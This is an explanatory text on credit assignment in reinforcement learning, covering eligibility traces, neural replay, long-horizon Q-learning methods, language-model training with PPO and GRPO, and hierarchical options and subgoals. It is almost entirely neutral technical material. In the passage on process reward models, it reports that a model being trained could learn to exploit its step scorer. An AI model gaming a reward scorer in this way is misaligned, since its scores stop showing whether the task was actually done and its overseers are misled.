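If people learn by TD(0), a single success should teach them about the last choice before the reward but nothing about the choice before that. Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, using a game with six states and a goal. In each state, represented by a picture, a sound or a position on the screen, the player pressed one of two buttons. The computer assigned the buttons' effects during play so that everyone's first three presses led to the goal, whichever buttons they chose. After that, the assigned effects stayed fixed.

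In one of the next two rounds, each player started somewhere new and arrived at the state that had been two presses from the goal. When this happened in the second round, after only one reward, TD(0) predicted that players would choose the correct button half the time, but they chose it 85% of the time. Their pupils also widened more at that state than they had before the reward.

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether the players were simply repeating what they remembered pressing. Ten people revisited the state without any reward in between, and they repeated their choice 56% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. The 32 trials of this kind were too few to exclude a mild tendency to repeat, but only a very strong one would explain 85%.

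When the researchers fitted a learning model with traces to the players' choices, the best values of λ were between 0.69 and 0.96, depending on the type of stimulus. The trace lasted about ten seconds, but its decay may not depend on time. Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, found that the trace fades with the number of decisions a person makes. Lehmann and colleagues did not vary the pauses systematically, so their data can't show whether time or the number of decisions matters. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* studies a different kind of task, in which people learn to anticipate items in a sequence, and reports that traces play the main part in learning predictions that span several steps.

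TD(0) alone can't explain the 85% figure. But the players may not have used a trace, since a player who mentally went back over the first round after winning would do just as well in the second. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledged this, and grouped *n*-step returns and replay with traces. The two learners they tested that had explicit models could also have learned from one reward, but fitted the players' choices less well over all seven rounds.

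### Replay in the brain

The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains *place cells*. Each fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place, so the cells fire in sequence as a rat runs along a track. In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats stopped at the end of a track, where they had food, the same cells often fired again in reverse order within a fraction of a second. This happened even after a rat's first run on a new track. Foster and Wilson pointed out that this reverse replay at the moment of reward could help an animal learn which places had led to the reward.

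Animals also replay routes forward, and replay places far from where they are. Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, proposed a single rule for all of this. An animal should replay whichever memory would bring it the most extra reward through better choices. *Exploring replay* (2025) describes the scheme as a combination of Dyna and prioritized sweeping, in which each replayed step updates the value of one action. The priority of a step is the product of two quantities:

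Gain = Σₐ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] Q_new(s, a)

Need = the expected number of future visits to s, discounted by how far off they are

Suppose an agent is equally likely to pick up the key or walk past it. A replay would raise the value of picking it up to 0.4, leave walking past at 0, and make the agent pick up the key 75% of the time. The gain is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the agent is in the start room and about to enter the corridor, the need is 0.9 and the priority is 0.09. If it won't be in the corridor for another 20 steps, the priority is only about 0.012. A replay that wouldn't change any choice has no gain, even if it corrects a large error.

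Unexpected food creates a gain at the place just before it, then at the place before that, so replay after a reward should tend to run backward. Replay should tend to run forward before a journey, because need is then greatest for the places just ahead.

Several results fit the backward half of this. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* (2025), experimenters made the reward at one end of a track larger than the reward at the other. On a familiar track, reverse replay at the better end rose from 0.0033 to 0.0128 events per second, with no significant increase at the other end. But a group of control rats showed no such effect on a familiar track. A reward that has just been increased is also surprising, so the result leaves open whether the reward's size or the surprise drives replay.

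Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, designed a task to separate the two. Six rats foraged in a maze with three arms, which at first gave sugar water on 75%, 50% and 25% of valid visits. A reward in the worst arm was the same size as one in the best, but more surprising. The researchers fitted Q-learning to each rat's choices, adding replay between the daily sessions. Replaying the choices with the largest recent prediction errors significantly improved the fit, but replaying choices at random or favouring those with the highest values did not. When they shuffled the order of the trials, no kind of replay helped.

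Recordings from three more rats gave partial support. During rest after the task, pairs of cells in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning about reward, became active together again. The most strongly reactivated pairs had fired more after a less expected reward. Pairs with one cell in the hippocampus and one in the striatum seemed instead to reflect how likely the reward was. Roscow and colleagues cautioned that recordings from two regions cannot directly test the competing explanations.

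The experiment is better evidence for surprise than for Mattar and Daw's rule, because it did not include gain times need among the kinds of replay it compared. It also did not test whether replay carries value back along a chain, since each trial was a single choice with an immediate result. Surprise alone does not easily explain an earlier finding that Roscow and colleagues discuss. When experimenters removed the reward from one end of a track, replay there decreased, although a missing reward is surprising too. Gain may explain this. A rat on a straight track has nowhere better to go, so learning that the reward is gone does little to change its choices.

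Some researchers doubt that replay serves decisions in this way. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a review, describes evidence that replay often has little to do with an animal's next choice, and that it favours places that were rewarding in the past or that the animal hasn't visited recently. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) presents a model that reproduces many findings about replay using only principles of memory, with no aim of improving behaviour. Replaying places the animal hasn't visited recently makes sense if replay exists to keep memories from fading.

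The two uses may coexist. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had taken less often recently. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* links the two uses to stages of learning in rats. Replay predicted the rats' later choices when they were starting to revise an old preference, but not on an earlier day when the rewards had changed and their preferences had not.

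Replay can occur without the hippocampus. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order for a reward. While the mice slept, cells in the dorsal striatum replayed the patterns of activity that had accompanied the sequence, sometimes up to 20 times faster than when the mice were awake. The replay continued after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus on both sides, and the content of the replay predicted how much the mice later improved.

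Most of this replay ran forward. If each replayed step triggered only a one-step update, each forward replay would move value back by one port, and value would reach the first poke only after several replays. A trace that lasted through the replay could carry value back to the first poke in a single replay. These replays may also change no values and simply strengthen the links between successive movements, which would improve a practised sequence just as well.

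## Learned values over long horizons in large neural networks

Most of the agents described so far store a separate value for each state in a table. A robot with a camera, or a program that writes text, almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so its designers replace the table with a *function approximator*, usually a neural network that computes a value from a description of the state. All the values depend on the same adjustable numbers, the network's weights, so the network can give a sensible value to a new state, as Tesauro's did in backgammon. But an update for one state also changes the values of others, and some error nearly always remains. Over a long chain of states, small errors can add up until the values near the start are useless.

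### When values run away

Sometimes the errors grow without limit. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and gives state A the value *w* and state B the value 2*w*. A leads to B, B leads to the end of the run, and neither step earns a reward, so both values should be 0. *w* starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.1. The target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.8 above the current estimate, so the update raises *w* to 1.08. This also raises B's value to 2.16, which makes the next target for A higher. If the agent learns only from the step out of A, *w* grows by 8% with every update.

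If the agent also learns from the step out of B, the weight falls instead. B's target is 0, and its value depends on *w* twice as strongly as A's, so this update lowers *w* from 1.08 to about 0.65. An on-policy agent makes both updates equally often because it always leaves B after arriving there. An off-policy agent may have plenty of data about the first step and little about the second.

A table would avoid the problem by keeping the two values separate, as would Monte Carlo learning by using the actual return of 0. *w* grows without limit only when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined, which researchers call the *deadly triad*. The combination does not always cause divergence. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) used all three and learned to play Atari video games in 2013. Later versions also calculated their targets with a *target network*, an older copy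 of the main network, so that raising an estimate does not immediately raise its target.

Learned values can still rise far above any correct value in modern systems. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to cross a maze. Each step gave a reward of −1 or 0, so no correct value could be above 0. In 14 of 15 training runs with one-step targets, the average learned value rose above 0 and later exceeded 900.

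### How small errors add up

Values can also be badly wrong without diverging. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show why in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* by adding up *residuals*, which are TD errors with their signs reversed. In a chain of H steps with no discounting, no randomness and a known value at the end, the network's error at any step is the sum of the residuals from there to the end, as in the earlier comparison with Monte Carlo learning.

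Suppose every residual in a chain of 1,000 steps is 0.1 in size. If the signs are random, the residuals partly cancel and the error at the start is typically 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. If they all have the same sign, the error is 100. The training loss, which is the average squared residual, is 0.01 in both cases, so a small loss does not guarantee accurate values. Residuals can easily share a sign, for example when all rewards are negative and the network shrinks its values slightly towards 0.

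Discounting limits the build-up of errors by giving distant errors less weight, but it also gives distant rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.995, a reward 4,000 steps away has about two billionths of its full value. A network would have to detect differences that small to choose well at the start.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the effect with a *combination lock*, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step loses the agent 1 point until it reaches the end. At the start, H steps from the end, the correct action is worth −H and the wrong one −(H + 1), because a mistake there wastes only one step. A mistake near the end wastes nearly H steps, so the gap in value between the two actions is smallest at the start, where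 the most error has accumulated.

The researchers trained one DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step returns, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The correct values were the same for both, and the training data covered every state and action. As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster. Its TD errors were similar to those of the 64-step version, but its values were much less accurate, especially far from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

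In a modified version of the lock, Xu and colleagues found that the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. The residuals themselves must have grown, because eight times as many residuals of the same size would make the error only 2.8 times as large if their signs were random, and eight times as large if their signs were the same.

Slow learning may be part of the reason. In most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues moved the target network 0.5% of the way towards the main network at each update. At that rate, a change in value takes about 200 updates to pass from one state to the one before it, and about 820,000 to cross 4,096 states, out of a million updates in training. Longer returns carry value across the same distance in fewer steps. This both speeds up learning and limits the build-up of error, so these experiments do not fully separate the two benefits.

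### A billion steps of experience

Park and colleagues also asked whether enough data would solve the problem. They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot try anything new. In one of their four simulated tasks, a humanoid robot had to cross a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm had to solve a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours, and in the last, the arm had to rearrange eight cubes. The recordings showed robots wandering through the maze, pressing buttons at random or moving cubes at random. The agent had to combine parts of these recordings to reach the goals it was given.

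The largest datasets contained a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual number. The researchers also made the tasks easier by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images and removing goals unlike anything in the data. Even so, none of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely with the cubes. Performance often stopped improving long before the data ran out. A network 35 times as large, with 591 million weights, took eight days to train and still did not master the tasks.

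The recordings were probably good enough, because the same methods succeeded with fewer objects when using data from the same source. Switching one method from one-step to n-step returns substantially improved its results on many tasks, with the same network and training objective. In the maze, the best of the four standard methods was the one that learned values without temporal-difference learning.

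Longer returns did not help with the eight cubes, however. Only methods that first chose an intermediate state and then the actions to reach it made progress there. A long task can therefore make it harder to learn what to do, even if the values are accurate. No method mastered all four tasks.

### Longer returns and careless data

Longer returns have a cost when the agent learns off-policy, because they include rewards that followed someone else's actions. Let the *advantage* of an action be its value minus the value of the state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the agent's policy is close to the best possible, the advantages of recorded actions are zero or negative. In a deterministic world without discounting, rₜ₊₁ + V(sₜ₊₂) is the value of the recorded action at step t + 1, which equals V(sₜ₊₁) + Aₜ₊₁. If Qₜ is the correct value of the recorded action at step t, a two-step target is therefore:

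rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + V(sₜ₊₂) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) + Aₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + Aₜ₊₁

A two-step target is wrong by the advantage of the second action, and an n-step target is wrong by the sum of the advantages of the n − 1 actions after the first. The first action causes no bias because its value is what the agent is trying to learn. For example, if a robot loses 1 point per step and the recorded robot paused once after its first action, the target is 1 point too low.

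Xu and colleagues extend this to the whole chain by dividing it into H/n blocks. Each block adds one random error and n − 1 advantages:

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²Ā²

L is the average squared training error and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions. The random errors partly cancel, but the advantages do not, because they all have the same sign.

Suppose that H is 1,000 and L is 1. One robot pauses once in 1,000 steps and another once in 20. The formula gives these errors at the start:

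| Steps in each return | Careful robot | Careless robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 46.1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 49.6 |

Long returns work best for the careful robot's data, and one-step returns for the careless robot's. Real recordings contain good and bad stretches, so no single n is right throughout. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the training errors as independent noise. The table also assumes that L is the same for every n.

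Xu and colleagues' method, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), tests at each step whether to extend the return. It compares the recorded action with several actions from a network that imitates the data. If the value network rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best of these, the return continues through it. Otherwise the return stops and uses an estimate for the rest. Watkins had similarly cut eligibility traces when the agent departed from its best action, but a robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so a recorded movement almost never matches the best one exactly.

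The researchers tested HQL on the combination lock with some wrong actions in the data. When 0.2% of the later actions were wrong, 88% of the 64-step recordings still contained no mistake, but the 64-step learner's values diverged. HQL had smaller errors than both one-step and 64-step learning for every length of lock. Across six sets of robot tasks, HQL succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the best ordinary TD method, which used eight-step returns. A version that always extended its returns did worst on average.

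The formula does not easily explain the improvement, however, because 77% of HQL's targets extended only one step and none extended more than six. The average target extended about 1.3 steps, which would reduce the random part of the error by only about an eighth. Xu and colleagues conclude that choosing which returns to extend matters more than extending them far. This choice depends on the value network's own ratings, which may be wrong.

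### Valuing several actions at once

Another way to shorten the chain is to choose and value several actions together as an *action chunk*, a short sequence that the agent carries out without reconsidering. For a chunk of h actions, the target is the sum of h discounted rewards plus γʰ times the value of the next chunk. The recorded actions cause no bias here because they are part of the chunk being valued.

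In *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, Song, Park and Lee (2026) calculate that chunks reduce the accumulated error from a scale of 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and chunks of h = 8 actions, the scale falls from 100 to about 13. But the agent cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk. If the best next move depends on whether a cube slips, even perfectly learned chunk values will be too low. The agent also cannot switch halfway through a chunk from one recorded route to a better one.

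Long chunks are also hard to search. The humanoid robot has 21 joint controls, so a chunk of eight actions contains 168 numbers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a method that used chunks reached 100% on two sets of robot-arm tasks but 0% in both humanoid mazes. Its average rose from 45% to 81% when the researchers combined it with HQL. Song and colleagues' method uses chunks only to guide a second network, which estimates the value of single actions and can still react at every step.

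### Using recorded returns as a lower limit

An n-step return treats recorded actions as if the agent would repeat them. Abraham and colleagues use the same recordings to set a lower limit. Acting as well as possible must be worth at least as much, on average, as following the recorded actions for a while and acting well afterwards:

Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Gᵢ:ⱼ + γʲ⁻ⁱ maxₐ Q\*(sⱼ, a)

Here Gᵢ:ⱼ is the discounted reward between steps i and j, and the asterisk marks the best possible values. Suppose the network gives the corridor in the earlier key example a value of 0.5. If a recorded agent gets from there to the food in three steps, the corridor must be worth at least 0.81, so the method raises the network's estimate. If the agent instead wanders for 20 steps before finding the food, the recording shows only that the corridor is worth at least 0.135. An ordinary long return would pull the estimate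 down towards 0.135, but the new method leaves it at 0.5.

A similar rule sets an upper limit on values. Suppose the corridor is worth 0.81 and the open door two steps later has an estimated value of 2. Discounted over two steps, going to the door would be worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, twice the corridor's value, even though that value already assumes the best possible actions. The method therefore lowers the door's value. It adds both corrections to the usual one-step update, and together they made training about 5% slower.

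In the giant humanoid maze, one-step learning never succeeded. The best n-step learner used four steps and succeeded 38.4% of the time, while a 64-step learner succeeded 6.1% of the time. The new method used recordings of 64 steps and reached 75.7%, with values that never rose above 0. Its limits hold on average, but it applies them to single recordings, so one lucky result can raise a value too far. With random disturbances added to the robots' movements, the method still did at least as well as one-step learning.

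### Building long routes from short ones

If the task is to reach a given state in as few steps as possible, value does not have to move back one step at a time. Let V(s, g) be the value of getting from state s to goal g, with a reward of 1 on arrival. If the shortest route takes d steps, V(s, g) is γᵈ. A route through an intermediate state w cannot be shorter than the shortest route, so:

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

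The two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route. An agent that knows the values of all 512-step routes can therefore calculate the value of a 1,024-step route by multiplying two of them. Starting from single steps, it reaches 1,024 steps in ten doublings, while one-step learning needs more than a thousand successive updates.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a practical method. The method considers only halfway states that lie between s and g in the same recording, because taking the best of every possible halfway state could inflate the values, as taking the maximum can in Q-learning. On each of three tasks, it performed about as well as the best n-step learner, without having to tune n.

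The method picks its halfway points at random and may calculate a long route's value before it has accurate values for the shorter parts. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, instead split each recorded route in half repeatedly until they reach single steps, then train the network on the shortest pieces first. This gives the value of the recorded route, which may not be the best one. A second update, based on n-step returns, finds shorter routes by joining parts of different recordings. They call the method DCRL and report these success rates, in per cent:

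| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| Smaller button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 47 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
| Larger button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 37 | 51 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 33 | 45 | 55 | 64 |

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* introduces SHARSA, a method that chooses intermediate states and learns values for them. SHARSA leads on the cube tasks, which are shorter than the maze, so task length is not the only source of difficulty.

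When Jeon and Lee trained the network on the longest pieces first, success in the maze fell from 93% to 18%. Splitting routes at random points instead of halfway made almost no difference, as long as the shorter pieces came first. The size of DCRL's lead over Transitive RL is less certain. In a separate comparison in the maze, with the same number of examples in each update, Transitive RL scored 54% rather than 79%.

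Both methods assume that an action always has the same result. If chance affects how long each half of a journey takes, and the two halves tend to go well or badly together, multiplying their average values gives the wrong answer. The methods also apply only to reaching goals. A task that gives different rewards along the way has no simple rule like this for combining two halves.

### Credit for the steps of a written answer

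A similar problem arises when language models learn to reason. A model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question and the text so far, and the action is the next token. In mathematics, the model often receives a reward only at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The step that decided the result may have come thousands of tokens earlier.

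*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is an actor-critic method. The language model is the actor. The critic is a second network, often just as large, that estimates the chance of success from each point in the text. PPO calculates a token's credit from the TD errors at that token and all later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

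Training then makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely, while limiting how far each update changes the model. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, a common choice, a TD error at the end of the answer counts at only 0.6% of its full weight toward the credit of a token 100 places earlier. The credit for tokens near the start of a long answer therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. If λ is also 1, a token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point.

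*DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same credit. If two of eight answers are correct, tokens in those two each get about 1.73 and tokens in the other six each get about −0.58.

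GRPO gives every step in an answer the same credit, so it rewards a mistake that the model later corrected as much as the correction. It can distinguish the two only over many answers, since useful steps appear more often in correct ones. This is close to the equal sharing of credit that Minsky thought would work badly. But GRPO does not bootstrap, so it avoids the build-up of error along the chain, and it does not require training a critic. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

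A language model can also return to any earlier point and try again, which a robot usually can't do. *VinePPO*, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues presented in 2025, uses this to estimate the value of a partial answer by having the model finish it several times and counting the successes. They found that PPO's critic was little better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps. VinePPO reached PPO's highest accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates and in as little as a third of the time.

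Those tests used fairly small models and short answers. Sampling takes a lot of compute when an answer has hundreds of steps, and a few samples give only a rough estimate. With nine continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, so nine continuations can't reliably show that a step improves the chance of success by five points.

Better training can also make critics more useful. In *VAPO* (2025), Yu Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-weight model that scored 60% on a 2024 mathematics competition. With the same starting model, DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, had scored 50%, and ordinary PPO scored 5%. VAPO's score fell to 11% when the critic was not trained separately before the main training. The critic learned from complete returns (λ = 1), so the result did not depend on bootstrapping to train the values. The competition had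 only 30 problems, and VAPO included several changes besides the critic's separate training.

A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step directly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that such a model was better at choosing correct solutions from a large set than one trained only on whether final answers were correct. Using step scores as rewards during training has had mixed results. Shao and colleagues found in their GRPO experiments that training with step scores worked better than training with scores for final answers alone. But DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 listed process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a step and judge whether it was correct, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the scorer.

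Results also depend on how a method combines the scores. Jie Cheng and colleagues reported in *Stop Summation* (2025) that training collapsed almost immediately when a step's credit was the sum of the later scores. When they used the lowest later score instead, the model performed about as well as one trained on final results, with about 30% as many training steps. Adding easy steps can raise the sum but not the lowest score.

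These studies used different models and tasks, so they do not establish a single best method. Sampling continuations has the clearest advantage in judging individual steps, but it requires the most computation. Developers who publish their methods mostly still compare whole answers. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1 and for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team replaced GRPO in 2025 with a variant called GSPO, which in its standard form also gives every token in an answer the same credit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published few details of how their latest models assign credit.

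## Subgoals and whole plans as carriers of value

Value can spread back over a long interval in one update if the thing being valued lasts for the whole interval. A trip to the shops takes thousands of small movements, but an agent that values the trip as a unit can update the trip's value once, on arrival, without passing value back through every movement. The thing being valued may be a course of action or, in some accounts of the brain, a thought that stays in mind until the reward arrives.

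### Options

In 1999 Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave courses of action that take several steps a standard form, the *option*. An option has a set of states where the agent can start it, a policy that chooses the actions while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. In the earlier key example, "fetch the key" could be an option that starts in the start room or the corridor and ends when the agent has the key. An ordinary action is also an option, one that lasts a single step.

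Suppose the agent starts option o at time t, and the option lasts k steps. When it ends, the agent makes a single update:

Q(Sₜ, o) ← Q(Sₜ, o) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(Sₜ₊ₖ, o′) − Q(Sₜ, o)]

The target for an option's value looks like a k-step return but, as with an action chunk, the actions inside it cause no bias. Unlike a chunk, an option can react to events along the way, because its policy picks each action based on the state the agent has just reached.

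Take a chain of 100 steps with a reward of 1 at the end, a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.5. The agent completes the chain on every run.

| | Single steps | Ten options of ten steps | One option of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per run | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Run on which the start first gets value | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Runs until the start reaches half its limit | 199 | 19 | 1 |
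| Limit of the start's value | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With ten options, the first success raises the last option's value to 0.5 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.46. On the second run, the value of the option before it rises to about 0.21. The limit is the same in every column because the discount still applies at every step.

Options also make a first success more likely. If the agent chooses at random among four actions at each of the 100 steps, and only one is right each time, in practice it will never reach the reward. If it instead makes ten choices among four options, it will reach the reward about once in a million runs.

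All this assumes that the agent can already carry out the options. The final reward is too far away to help much in learning them, so designers usually add a *pseudo-reward*, a signal that marks the completion of an option's subgoal. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues give the example of adding cream to coffee, which brings the first sip closer but is not rewarding yet (*A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, 2011). The pseudo-reward trains only the actions inside the option and does not count towards the return, so the agent has no reason to keep adding cream. If each ten-step option in the chain has its own pseudo-reward, the agent can learn all ten options at once, and the value of each option's first step also reaches half its limit after 19 runs.

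Learning with options and similar units is known as *hierarchical reinforcement learning*. It can speed up learning, but Mas-Herrero (2019) points out that this happens mainly when the agent has learned the subgoals beforehand and they suit the goal. An agent that picks a bad option may go ten steps in the wrong direction before it chooses again. Options do not make new behaviour possible, since, as Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues note, any policy built from options in a Markov process has an equivalent built from single actions.

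### Planning among a few subgoals

An agent that always travels from one subgoal to the next may miss a shorter route that doesn't pass near any of them. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) use subgoals to spread value quickly without requiring the agent to travel through them.

The agent has a short list of subgoals and a model of the area around each. Given a state s and a nearby subgoal g, the model predicts r(s, g), the discounted reward expected on the way, and Γ(s, g), the discounted probability of getting there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a subgoal the agent is certain to reach in four steps has a Γ of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Because the model doesn't have to predict the next state, it avoids the errors that build up when an agent feeds a model's predictions back into the model.

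The agent calculates the value of each subgoal from the others, then uses these values to estimate the value of any ordinary state nearby:

v(g) = max over nearby g′ of [r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′)v(g′)]

v(s) = max over nearby g of [r(s, g) + Γ(s, g)v(g)]

The upper line is Bellman's equation for a world with only a handful of states, so a few sweeps are enough to solve it.

The simplest way to use v(s) would be as the target for ordinary learning, but the agent would then inherit every error in it, including the preference for going through subgoals. Lo and colleagues instead add a term to each reward, a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 as *potential-based shaping*:

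Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ)

In the key example, suppose the key is the only subgoal besides the end of the run. The key's value is 0.9, and the models give the corridor 0.81 and the start room 0.729. Stepping from the start room into the corridor adds 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. Going back adds 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154, and whistling in the corridor adds −0.081. The agent gets this feedback immediately, even if it hasn't reached the food and its own values are still zero.

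Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −v(S₀), which does not depend on what the agent does. They therefore cannot make a subgoal attractive in itself, and the best policy stays the best even if the subgoal values are wrong. The method helps little with Monte Carlo learning or PPO, because these add up rewards over a long stretch, which cancels most of the added terms.

In the first test, an agent had to cross four rooms joined by four doorways, with the doorways and the goal as subgoals. The researchers gave several learners the same single run of random wandering. SARSA changed only the value of the last action before the goal. SARSA with traces also changed the values of earlier actions, by smaller amounts the further back they were. SARSA with Goal-Space Planning changed the value of every action the agent had tried, raising some and lowering others. Over repeated runs, adding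 Goal-Space Planning to SARSA with traces helped it find the shortest path much sooner and do better from the first run. *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Roice, Panahi and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account, reports the same advantage with a penalty of 1 for every step.

The method also helped agents steer a ball around obstacles, with subgoals placed more or less at random. At positions that were not near any subgoal, the agents learned in the ordinary way. They needed fewer runs than the ordinary learner to find equally good routes. When the ball had momentum, so that agents had to take its speed into account, even those using the method needed about 50 more runs.

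These comparisons leave out a large part of the work, because the researchers chose the subgoals and trained the models in advance, and the learning curves do not count that experience. In the four rooms, the goal was itself a subgoal, so the models already contained information about where the reward was, which makes the good first run less surprising. The method still worked with fairly inaccurate models and mediocre subgoals, but very badly placed subgoals made learning slower than using no subgoals.

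An agent could also find its own subgoals. Cheng and Brown, in *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, let an agent wander at random, stored its path, and cut out every loop in which it returned to an earlier place. A neural network then learned to suggest subgoals from the places that remained. If the direct route to a goal takes ten steps and the route through a subgoal takes twelve, the subgoal scores 10/12, or 0.83. Subgoals from the shortened paths scored higher than subgoals from the full paths, and much higher than places picked at random.

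The network can repeat this step, taking each subgoal as the new goal, until it reaches one that is close by. It needs no value estimates, so poor early values cannot lead to poor subgoals. Adding the network to standard learners sped up both navigation and the control of a simulated robot arm. Cheng and Brown also compared their agent with people doing a treasure-hunting task in a brain scanner, and found similar patterns of activity in the agent's components and in brain regions that included the basal ganglia. This is weak evidence that brains find subgoals the same way, since any system that tracks the same goals and places might produce similar patterns.

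### Errors at subgoals in the human brain

*Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2008) applied hierarchical reinforcement learning to the brain. Unlike ordinary temporal-difference learning, the theory predicts that news about a subgoal will cause a prediction error even when it does not change the final reward.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested this in 2011 with a video game. Players used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then on to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. Suppose the package is 400 units from the truck and 350 from the house, then jumps to 150 from the truck and 600 from the house. The whole trip is still 750 units, so its value has not changed and the ordinary TD error is zero. But an option for reaching the package should now produce a positive error, because its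 pseudo-reward is closer. A jump away from the truck that leaves the total at 750 should produce a negative error.

Nine people played for an hour while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. On a third of the deliveries the package jumped farther from the truck, and on another third it jumped without changing either distance. Jumps that moved the package farther from the truck produced a more negative voltage over the middle of the head. Disappointing results cause a similar dip in other experiments, though the dip here peaked later.

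Thirty more people played in a brain scanner. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active the more a jump lengthened the trip to the package, even after the researchers accounted for how far the package had moved on the screen. The habenula, a small structure that responds to bad news, was also more active after these jumps than after the control jumps. In a separate group of 14, jumps that brought the package closer increased activity in the right nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, but not in the left.

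The players might have found picking up the package rewarding in itself, in which case ordinary TD learning would explain the results too. To check, the researchers asked 22 people to choose which of two packages to deliver. If pickup were rewarding, people should have preferred the package closer to the truck. Their choices depended strongly on the total distance (regression coefficient −7.6) but hardly at all on the distance to the package (−0.16, not reliably different from zero).

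In a later study, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned 30 people while the package, now an envelope, jumped closer to the truck. Activity rose again in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate. But a TD error is positive when prospects improve and negative when they worsen, whereas this region became more active in both cases. It may be responding to any important change in the prospects of reaching a subgoal. The need to correct the joystick is a less likely explanation, because players took about as long to start moving again after the closer jumps as after control jumps.

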